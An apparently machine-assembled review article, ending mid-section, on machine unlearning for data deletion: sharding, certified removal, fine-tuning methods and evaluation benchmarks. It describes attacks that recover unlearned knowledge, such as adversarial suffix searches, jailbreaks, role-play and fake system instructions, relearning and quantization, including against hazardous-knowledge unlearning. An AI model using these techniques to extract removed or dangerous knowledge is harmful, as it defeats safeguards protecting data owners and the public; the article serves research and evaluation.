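# Can machine unlearning reliably remove copyrighted or personal data from trained models?

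## What removal means, and the methods that guarantee it

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked what such a demand should mean for a model already trained on that data. Owners of copyright in books, articles and images now ask a similar question of the developers of generative models, which produce text or pictures. The forget set is the training data that a model should unlearn, and the retain set is the training data whose influence should stay. The standard of success is the reference model, which is the model a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

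A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output for each input, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets these numbers by giving the model a small batch of examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the correct ones, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same process that starts from a finished model and uses a smaller dataset. Most of what a useful model learns this way is general, but it also memorises some examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an example is memorised as the probability that a model trained with it predicts it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high because a model would not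 predict that label without having been trained on it.

An administrator can delete a customer's record from a database by finding its row, but a trained model has no corresponding row. Each example changes many parameters slightly, and those changes are mixed with the effects of many other examples. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that reversing the one step in which the record appeared isn't enough, because every update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced, so a record affects all later training. Training also uses random starting values and a random batch order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Formal definitions therefore compare distributions, meaning the range of models a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues,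 2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring the same distribution as retraining, so agreement on a list of test prompts is not sufficient.

### Removal and suppression

In recent years, the word "unlearning" has come to cover suppression as well as removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, separates the two. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content, whatever the parameters still hold. A filter that blocks a chatbot's answers is suppression, and so is most fine-tuning that steers a model away from a subject, an approach that "Who's Harry Potter?" (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) made famous. Most of what researchers call unlearning for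 generative models is suppression, which Bogen and colleagues think has more in common with alignment training than with unlearning.

They list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. First, suppression cannot replace removal, because the information may remain in the parameters and surface later. Second, removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model can generalise from the remaining data to something very like what the developer removed. Third, a model is not the same as its outputs, which depend partly on what the user types, yet researchers usually judge unlearning by outputs alone. Fourth, changing a model does not control what people do with a harmless-looking answer. Fifth, both removal and suppression tend to damage knowledge that nobody meant to change. The first two matter most for deletion requests, because if a law requires either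 removal or suppression, it may not accept the other.

### Exact unlearning, from sums to shards

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* showed how to delete a record from a model without retraining. Their method suits algorithms that use the training data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, needs only to know how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. The operator stores these totals with the model. To delete a record, the operator subtracts its contribution from each total and recomputes the model from the new totals. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and this subtraction less than a second. The result is exact, but the method works only if the algorithm fixes in advance which sums it will need. Neural networks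 don't meet this condition because what each training step computes from the data depends on the results of all the earlier steps, so correcting the first step changes every later one.

Bourtoule and colleagues got around this by changing how the model is built. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the training data into shards, so that each record sits in only one. The developer trains a model on each shard, with no exchange of information between models, and the system classifies new inputs by taking a vote among them. When someone asks for a record's deletion, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. The other models were not trained on the record, so the guarantee follows from the system's structure and needs no statistical argument. Slicing reduces the retraining slightly further. Each model trains on its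 shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the parameters before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last copy that predates the record.

With 20 shards of equal size, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random request misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so 50 random requests all miss it with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The developer can then expect to retrain 20(1 − 0.95^50), or about 18.5, shards, repeating about 92% of the original training. At 60 requests, the expected number is about 19. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding gave a speed-up only when there were fewer than three times as many requests as shards. They argue that real demand would stay within that range, citing Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, where requests came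 to roughly one in a million items.

Using more shards would save more retraining time, but each model would learn from less data. Beyond 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses dropped by 19 points. Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of such losses by starting every shard's model from a base model already trained on public data. The guarantee then covers the shards but not the base model, a limitation they do not dwell on.

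### Certified removal

A second line of work accepts a small difference from retraining, provided that someone can prove how small it is. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it as follows. Take any set T of possible models, and compare the probability that unlearning produces a model in T with the probability that retraining without the record does. Unlearning is certified at level ε if, for every T,

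e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities differ by at most about 10%, and at ε = 1 one can be up to about 2.7 times the other. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ. When ε is small, an attacker can learn little from any test on the finished model about whether the record was ever in the training data.

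The definition compares probabilities because similar parameters are not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight differs from zero only if a particular record was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight almost to zero produces a model very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the record was used. Their own method uses the slope and curvature of the model's error to estimate where training would have ended without the record, and moves the parameters there in a single step. To hide the small trace this leaves, the developer must have added random noise to the original training, before anyone asked for a deletion.

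The proof holds only for linear models whose error function is convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Each deletion can also leave some error behind, and the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of deletions. To handle neural networks, Guo and colleagues had to place a linear model on top of features learned either from public data, which the certificate does not cover, or through differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the result.

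### Why an ordinary language model is out of reach

Neither SISA nor this kind of certificate works on a large language model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Such a model is a single network trained on one pooled dataset, so there is no shard to retrain and usually no saved copy from before the model saw the record. Bogen and colleagues, including two of SISA's inventors, point out that Meta's Llama 3 405B cannot now be made compatible with a method that had to be part of its training. The certificate's single-step correction fails for other reasons. A neural network's error function has many minima instead of one, ordinary training doesn't add the masking noise, and the curvature calculation needs an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10^18 entries for a model with a billion parameters. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a January 2026 survey, concludes that exact methods generally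 fail at modern scale.

Work since 2025 has narrowed the gap, mostly for developers who plan ahead. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built language models of up to 37 billion parameters out of detachable modules. Each data owner trains a module on its own data alongside a frozen public model, and a routing component decides which modules process each piece of text. Detaching a module removes everything its owner contributed, without retraining. But deleting a single record means retraining its module, and a novel quoted at length on public web pages stays in the shared public model. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to fine-tuning. They merge up to 2,500 separately tuned models, and a deletion takes up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

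Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, keeps the ordinary training loop and records it. The system logs which examples entered each step, along with the random seed and the learning rate, and periodically saves copies of the model. To delete records, it returns to the last copy made before any of them appeared and replays the rest of the training with their contribution set to zero. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched, bit for bit, a separate run that had zeroed the same records. Removing a random 5% of the data took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. Deleting m randomly placed records requires replaying about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, which is half for a single record and 95% for twenty. The experiments covered only further training of published models on one graphics processor, and left the models' original training unchanged.

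*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) extends certified removal, in theory, to models that already exist, because its method places no conditions on the error function or on how the model was originally trained. The method caps the size of the parameters, then fine-tunes on the retain set while capping each update and adding random noise to it. The noise gradually masks any remaining trace of the forget set, and the fine-tuning repairs some of the damage. However, the noise added to each parameter depends on the length of the whole parameter vector. This may be too much noise for a model with billions of parameters, since each one is a tiny part of that length.

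Other recent theory stays closer to Guo and colleagues' original work. *SoK* (May 2026), an overview, lists several attempts to extend certificates to deep networks. But *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the working example in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) is still regression with a linear model. For a book or a personal record in the original training data of an ordinary language model, retraining remains the only practical way to guarantee removal.

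### What perfect removal leaves open

A model retrained without the deleted examples may still predict some of them correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a model that has learned to recognise shapes and must now unlearn two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because there were few others like it. They propose using "untraining" for removing particular examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent.

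Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a concept can come back even after the developer removes it completely. In their example, a model has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. To prevent discussion of tigers, the developer deletes that concept perfectly, but "big", "striped" and "cat" remain because they are needed for zebras and other permitted subjects. If a user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Language models can pick up new definitions from a prompt without any change to their parameters (in-context learning), so no unlearning method can prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need content filters.

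The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. It expressly excludes unlearning for privacy and focuses on developers who want a model to be incapable of something, such as helping to make a bomb. The argument is much weaker for the data that deletion requests usually concern. Nobody can derive a page of a novel or a stranger's telephone number from general knowledge the way one derives a tiger from stripes. A user who pastes the page into the prompt already has it, and so gains nothing that removal was supposed to withhold. Bogen and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which a user supplies someone's address and demographic details and the model infers that person's state of health from what it learned about similar people. The user gets at least an informed guess, but the guess does not depend on the deleted record, and retraining without the record would not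 prevent it.

Fictional characters are easier to reproduce after removal, since a short description goes a long way towards rebuilding them, and sometimes the retain set alone is enough. CommonCanvas is an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which the character appears, taken at places like Disney World. When Bogen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it drew a figure that a court might well find substantially similar to Disney's. If this is a failure, retraining did not cause it, because the retain set still contained images of the character. A developer who wanted to remove him would have had to find every personal photograph in which he appears.

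*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that exact unlearning can itself expose the deleted data to someone who has both the original and the unlearned model.

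## Unlearning by fine-tuning, and what can be recovered afterwards

Retraining a large language model costs too much for most purposes, so developers who want one to forget something usually fine-tune it. This is approximate unlearning, which alters the existing model to resemble the reference model, normally with no proof of how close the two are. In the best-known attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), two Microsoft researchers tried to make Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, forget the Harry Potter novels.

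### The Harry Potter experiment

For every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the novels, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model not trained on them would have predicted. They rejected the more obvious approach of running training in reverse, which penalises the model whenever it predicts the next word correctly, because most of a novel is ordinary English. If a character says "Hello. My name is", penalising the prediction "Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is". The penalty also doesn't supply a suitable replacement. In a sentence about Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less likely only makes "Hermione" the top prediction.

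They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels, along with synthetic discussions and blog posts about them. This reinforced copy drifts towards Harry Potter with little prompting, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose scores rise in the reinforced copy are therefore likely to be specific to the books. But the original model often scored "Ron" so highly already that more training hardly raised the score. To handle these cases, they used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 distinctive terms with a generic replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They then ran the original model on the text with these replacements to get its prediction for each next token.

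A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the highest score marks its likeliest prediction. The method combines the two models' scores as follows:

v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here v_baseline contains the original model's scores on the translated text, and v_reinforced contains the reinforced copy's scores on the untranslated text. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only increases count, and α is 5. Take a passage in which Hermione clutches at Ron, with invented scores. If "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced copy, its generic score is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. If "her" scores 6 in both, it stays at 6 and becomes the new label. ("Her" is in fact the label that the procedure produced for this passage.)

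The last stage is to fine-tune the original model on the untranslated novels, with the generic labels as the correct answers. About 150 training steps were enough. Because a boy called Harry would sometimes introduce himself as Jon, the training ignored each translated term after its first appearance in a passage.

Eldan and Russinovich report that the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, against 184,000 for Meta's original training. They also wrote 300 prompts meant to draw out knowledge of the books and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The model's "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and it now described Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, fell from 0.577 to 0.557, and its scores on six other general benchmarks fell by less than 0.03.

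Some knowledge remained. For instance, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, although Eldan and Russinovich judged that no leak went beyond what a reader could find on Wikipedia. They expected their prompts to miss things that a determined attacker could extract. They noted that the series is full of invented names, which probably made it easier to unlearn, and that GPT-4 already contained knowledge of the books when they used it to build the dictionary. They doubted that the method would work unchanged on non-fiction, where the content lies more in ideas than in unusual words. They released the model on Microsoft's research blog and invited readers to try to recover the erased knowledge.

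### What outsiders found

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the released model and found that part of the original result held. The model still showed less familiarity with Harry Potter than Llama-2 did, both in Spanish and Russian and under jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels brought it close to Llama-2's level before such fine-tuning, but any model would learn something about Harry Potter from those sentences.

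Their quiz was stronger evidence against the claim than the familiarity score. That score rises when a model uses words specific to Harry Potter, which the method trains it to avoid. On trivia questions with two possible answers, the released model did almost as well as the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. For easy questions, the probes found the right answer as often in the unlearned model as in the original. The unlearned model had also lost some familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films, a side effect the general benchmarks had not detected.

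*I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* raised a different doubt about such scores by reporting that simple prompts, which change no parameters, gave results comparable to fine-tuning. In the Harry Potter case, Lynch and colleagues found that telling Llama-2 to feign ignorance did not reduce its familiarity to the released model's level. Still, a good score on a test is poor evidence of removal if an instruction alone can come close to it.

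To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, automated the search for leaks. Their program, LURK, adds a string of nonsense characters to a question and keeps adjusting the string until the answer contains a reference specific to the series. They applied the Harry Potter method to several models themselves. On Llama-2-7b, the search raised the share of prompts that produced a leak from 0% to 8%, so the unlearning held up fairly well. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share from 23% to 67%. A single reference counted as a leak, and To and Le did not run the search on a model that had never seen the books. It is therefore hard to tell from the percentages how much knowledge survived, but they do show that ordinary prompts miss many leaks.

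### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Most other methods add together two training objectives, one to move the model away from the forget set and one to preserve its performance on the retain set. Gradient ascent, the reversed training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected, tends to ruin the model when used alone because it has no built-in stopping point.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. If r is a text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, NPO's gradient is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent, where β is a setting. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead trains the model so that text from the forget set moves the activations of certain layers towards a random direction, while trying to leave activations on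 other text unchanged. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods and finds that those in the gradient ascent and NPO family often forget too much and break the model's ability to write about the forgotten subject, while RMU and its relatives preserve that ability better.

### Does the information stay in the weights?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as removed if the mutual information between the model's final weights (its parameters) and the fact is zero, meaning that the weights give no clue to what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning removes the fact, it should be impossible to tell from the final weights which of the two years was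 in the training data.

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model still holds the material it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger used a relearning test, which briefly trains the unlearned model further to see whether the material returns. The usual weakness of such tests is that the training may simply teach the material again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. If the model can recall those 157 after retraining, it must have held them all along.

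The knowledge did come back after retraining. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers, at settings where the model lost little of its other knowledge. The 88% figure overstates the share of knowledge recovered because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scores 60%, guessing among four options would already give a recovery rate of about 40%. Still, 88% is far above what guessing could produce.

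Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts taught in a separate round of fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model about invented people and then test methods for removing that knowledge, may therefore overstate how well those methods work on facts from the original training.

Even text that omits the unlearned information may be enough to recover it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on Harry Potter material, unlearned it with Eldan and Russinovich's method, and then retrained the model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. Before this retraining, the model named "Emily" as the champion of the house-elves. Afterwards it answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, such attacks recovered the missing name more than 70%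 of the time, but heavier unlearning made them harder. The attacker needs either the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it, so openly released models are most at risk.

### Recovery by rounding

Quantization can restore the information without any further training. Developers routinely quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that include some protection for the retain set. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantization, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

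Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and coarse rounding erases many of these changes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit rounding then uses steps of 200/8 = 25. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, it still rounds to 25, just as it would have without unlearning. Eight-bit rounding uses steps of 200/128, or about 1.6, and keeps 30 and 33 apart, which fits with the finding that it had little effect.

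Zhang and colleagues scored how closely models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text, on a scale to 100. A model unlearned with one gradient ascent variant scored 13.0 before 4-bit rounding and 75.6 after. The reference model, retrained without the novels, scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, which rules out rounding itself as the source of the text.

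Their remedy was to make larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. For one NPO variant, this cut the post-rounding score from 66.0 to 0. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one case the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to almost zero.

### Permanent forgetting without wrecking the model

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning by whether the forgetting is permanent and whether it leaves performance on the retain set intact. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to process 100 successive deletion requests on the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief fine-tuning on the forget set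 then raised accuracy to 80.0% on the forget set and 65.0% on the retain set. The fine-tuning could have taught the model the forget set afresh, but its data didn't include the retain set, so the recovery there is much harder to explain unless the knowledge had survived.

With a learning rate six times higher, the forgetting and the damage became permanent, and accuracy on both sets stayed near 2% even after relearning. Xu and colleagues found that how far a model's internal activity had shifted predicted whether relearning could restore the model. The shift averaged about 12 in the recoverable case and 133 in the other. Relearning restored some collapsed models that prompts, jailbreaks and quantization could not, so a developer who tried only those three methods would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

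They came close to permanent, targeted forgetting only with a method that updates selected influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised this only to 31.5%. However, the relearning data were unrelated to the forget set, so this was a much weaker attack than those above. The model had also lost 14 points on the retain set.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have a more promising defence, based on an account of why relearning is so easy. A few dominant patterns account for most of the variation in a model's internal activity, and many different texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these patterns. Training on almost any similar text then restores them, and the forgotten facts come back too. In a simplified model of the process, the share of a change that T steps of relearning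 undo is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is how much the activity varies along a pattern and c is a constant. If relearning has undone 95% of the change along a dominant pattern, it has undone only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore filters out the dominant patterns before calculating what to change. It works best when combined with CIR, an earlier technique that applies a similar filter to the parameter updates. Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B, starting from a method that disrupts the network's internal outputs. The table compares accuracy on the held-back facts after relearning with the original model's accuracy.

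| Forget set | Original model | Basic method | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so very little knowledge returned with both filters in place. General knowledge barely suffered, with scores on a broad exam falling from 65.1% to no lower than 63.8%. MCU also helped on models from two other families, and it is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. But failing to recover a fact with this attack doesn't prove that the fact was removed, because a different attack might still recover it. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantization. Omitting quantization matters because it rounds a model's weights, which can cancel small weight changes of any kind.

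Other defences try to make the unlearned state more stable, or train the model against simulated attacks. Fan and colleagues find that these defences protect unevenly. NPO and related methods generally resist relearning on part of the forget set better, while RMU and related methods better withstand fine-tuning for an unrelated task. A defender would need both kinds of protection, since relearning on the forget set is a deliberate attack and unrelated fine-tuning is what ordinary users do with an open model.

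### Hazardous knowledge, personal records and books

Safety researchers developed RMU and several of these defences to remove dangerous capabilities rather than to handle deletion requests. They want to release models that cannot help anyone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, even if a user bypasses the model's refusal training. Their standard benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the knowledge needed to do these things.

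Several early successes at unlearning did not last. Deeb and Roger recount that RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, but people got past it with prompts written by hand. Probes had also found little of the removed knowledge in RMU models, so a failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Hu and colleagues restored most of the quality of a model's hazardous answers by training it on general material from public articles, none of which answered the test questions. Fan and colleagues add that multiple-choice scores often overstate success because they don't measure what a model writes when it answers freely.

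A hazardous topic is in some ways harder to remove than a person's record. It has no fixed list of documents, it overlaps with legitimate science, and, as Shumailov and colleagues argued, a prompt can bring parts of it back even after perfect removal. But fine-tuning may suit personal records even less. Methods like RMU act on features that many texts share, and biographies resemble one another, so it is probably difficult to disturb one without disturbing the rest. When deletion requests come in batches, someone who holds a few of the deleted records could also use them to recover others, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Deeb and Roger tested invented names with random birth years, and Hu and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors, but models learn such facts in a separate round of fine-tuning. Historical dates are the closest these experiments come to personal records learned in a model's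 original training. Famous dates appear in training data many times, though, and a private address may appear once, so neither the 88% recovery nor the success of MCU necessarily applies to personal records.

A developer may want a model to forget the text of a book but keep general knowledge about it, which also appears in reviews, fan sites and film coverage. Hu and colleagues tested this case by making a model memorise passages from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn them. They next trained the model on general descriptions of the main characters that GPT-4 had written, with no text from the novels, and it began to reproduce sentences from the book again.

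## How success is measured, and whether outsiders can verify it

Approximate unlearning normally comes without proof, so researchers have to judge it by testing. Developers of large commercial systems seldom have a reference model for comparison, because training one would mean the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, concludes that researchers still rely on indirect measures and do not verify removal itself.

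### TOFU and forget quality

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a small, artificial forget set. Its data consists of 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, on each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on all of them, then apply an unlearning method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The reference model takes little compute because it only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors.

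Forget quality compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the reference model assign to right and wrong answers. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, after adjusting for length. If a model trained on facts about the author assigns 0.1 to the wrong answers on average and 0.4 to the right one, its "truth ratio" is 0.25. A model never trained on those facts might assign 0.2 to both, for a ratio of 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 means the models are distinguishable.

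A high p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test with few questions misses moderate differences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show the share of questions at or below each ratio. The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, so the gap must reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, a gap of about 0.10 is enough.

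In 2024 this hardly mattered, because the methods failed anyway. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on Llama-2-7B, and none scored above 0.01 on the 1% set. Some scored well on larger sets, but only by making the model unusable.

### The six criteria of MUSE

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the invented authors with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and set six criteria. For the data owner, the model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that it was in the training data. For the developer, the method should preserve performance on the retain set and handle both large forget sets and successive requests.

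Membership inference tests whether a model reveals what it was trained on. It estimates whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. Unlearning can fail this test by doing too little, which leaves the text more predictable than text the model never saw, or by doing too much, which makes it less predictable.

*MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models* tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, against 14.3 for a reference model trained without the novels. Plain gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) cut the overlap to zero, but performance on the retain set, the material the model was supposed to keep, also fell to zero. A version of Eldan and Russinovich's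 method cut the overlap to 18.0, but the model's score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, far above the reference model's 28.9. That result might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but not someone who wants the model to lose the facts as well.

On the news articles, only plain gradient ascent produced a model that came close to the reference model on membership inference tests, and that model could no longer answer questions about the articles it was meant to retain. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, performance also tended to drop with larger forget sets and with successive unlearning requests.

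### The case against the benchmarks

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that these benchmarks make unlearning look better than it is. Of the 72 papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% relied on separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31%. Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the questions in popular benchmarks, keeping the same topic and language and using no deliberate attacks. Some changes brought back supposedly forgotten information, and others revealed far more damage to retained knowledge than the original scores suggested. Methods were especially vulnerable to questions that combined forgotten and retained material, which the benchmarks mostly leave out.

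They also complain that developers can fit a method to the test. Benchmarks seldom hold back any questions, so a developer whose method filters or rewrites prompts has usually seen the test questions already. If the aim is to forget a subject rather than particular documents, those questions may be the only definition of what the model should forget.

Automatic scoring also adds errors. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a model's answer to repeated words, and the answer's word-overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the answer still included "English", the language an invented author wrote in.

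### Adversarial questions

By 2026 some methods did very well on TOFU. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether that success would hold up under hostile questioning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on all the TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these only add material to the prompt. Their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41 on the 1% set but below 0.01 on the 10% set, so the researchers left them out of the next stage.

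The other four methods, which change the model's parameters, were tested on the 1% set with eight types of adversarial question, including role-play, appeals to authority and fake system instructions. A second model wrote the questions and reworded those that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. SimNPO and AltPO in the table are variants of preference methods like NPO.

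| Method | Forget quality | Adversarial leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The rate depended heavily on the form of the question, from 45% for multiple choice against AltPO to 95% for text completion against RMU. Plain translations into seven languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of 1,116 answers, with Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all at zero. The 2.95% figure may be too low, because it is based on word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in another language.

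Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) presents the results as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. But the evidence comes from 40 questions about two invented authors. The 0.2 threshold for counting an answer as a leak is low, and the automated judge is unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the judge's three errors were false answers counted as leaks, including one that made up occupations for an author's parents and scored 0.739. The third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

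A more serious problem is that the study did not put the same questions to a model known to be untrained on the two authors. Without that control, we cannot tell how many of the leaks were guesses. The study's main example is a model correctly stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Maini and colleagues had found that models with no knowledge of the TOFU authors already scored 0.36 to 0.44, out of a maximum of 1, for word overlap with the correct answers. The judge's scores followed word overlap closely, with a correlation of 0.924, so an uninformed model might well pass the threshold often. Even the 87.5% is uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues attribute it to an "unprotected base model" without saying whether that model had been trained on the two authors, though presumably it had.

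Some knowledge clearly did survive. Several answers repeated long reference sentences almost word for word, including one on how an author's parents had shaped his style, and guessing would not produce such close matches. The study is good evidence that a model can score high on forget quality and still retain facts, but the leak rates don't measure how many facts remain.

The question-writing procedure comes from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter judge and recovered 8% to 60% of forgotten answers from a one-billion-parameter model, depending on the method. The model that writes the questions receives the correct answer and instructions not to reveal it, but in one of the paper's published examples, the rewritten question contained part of the answer.

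### When the test supplies the answer

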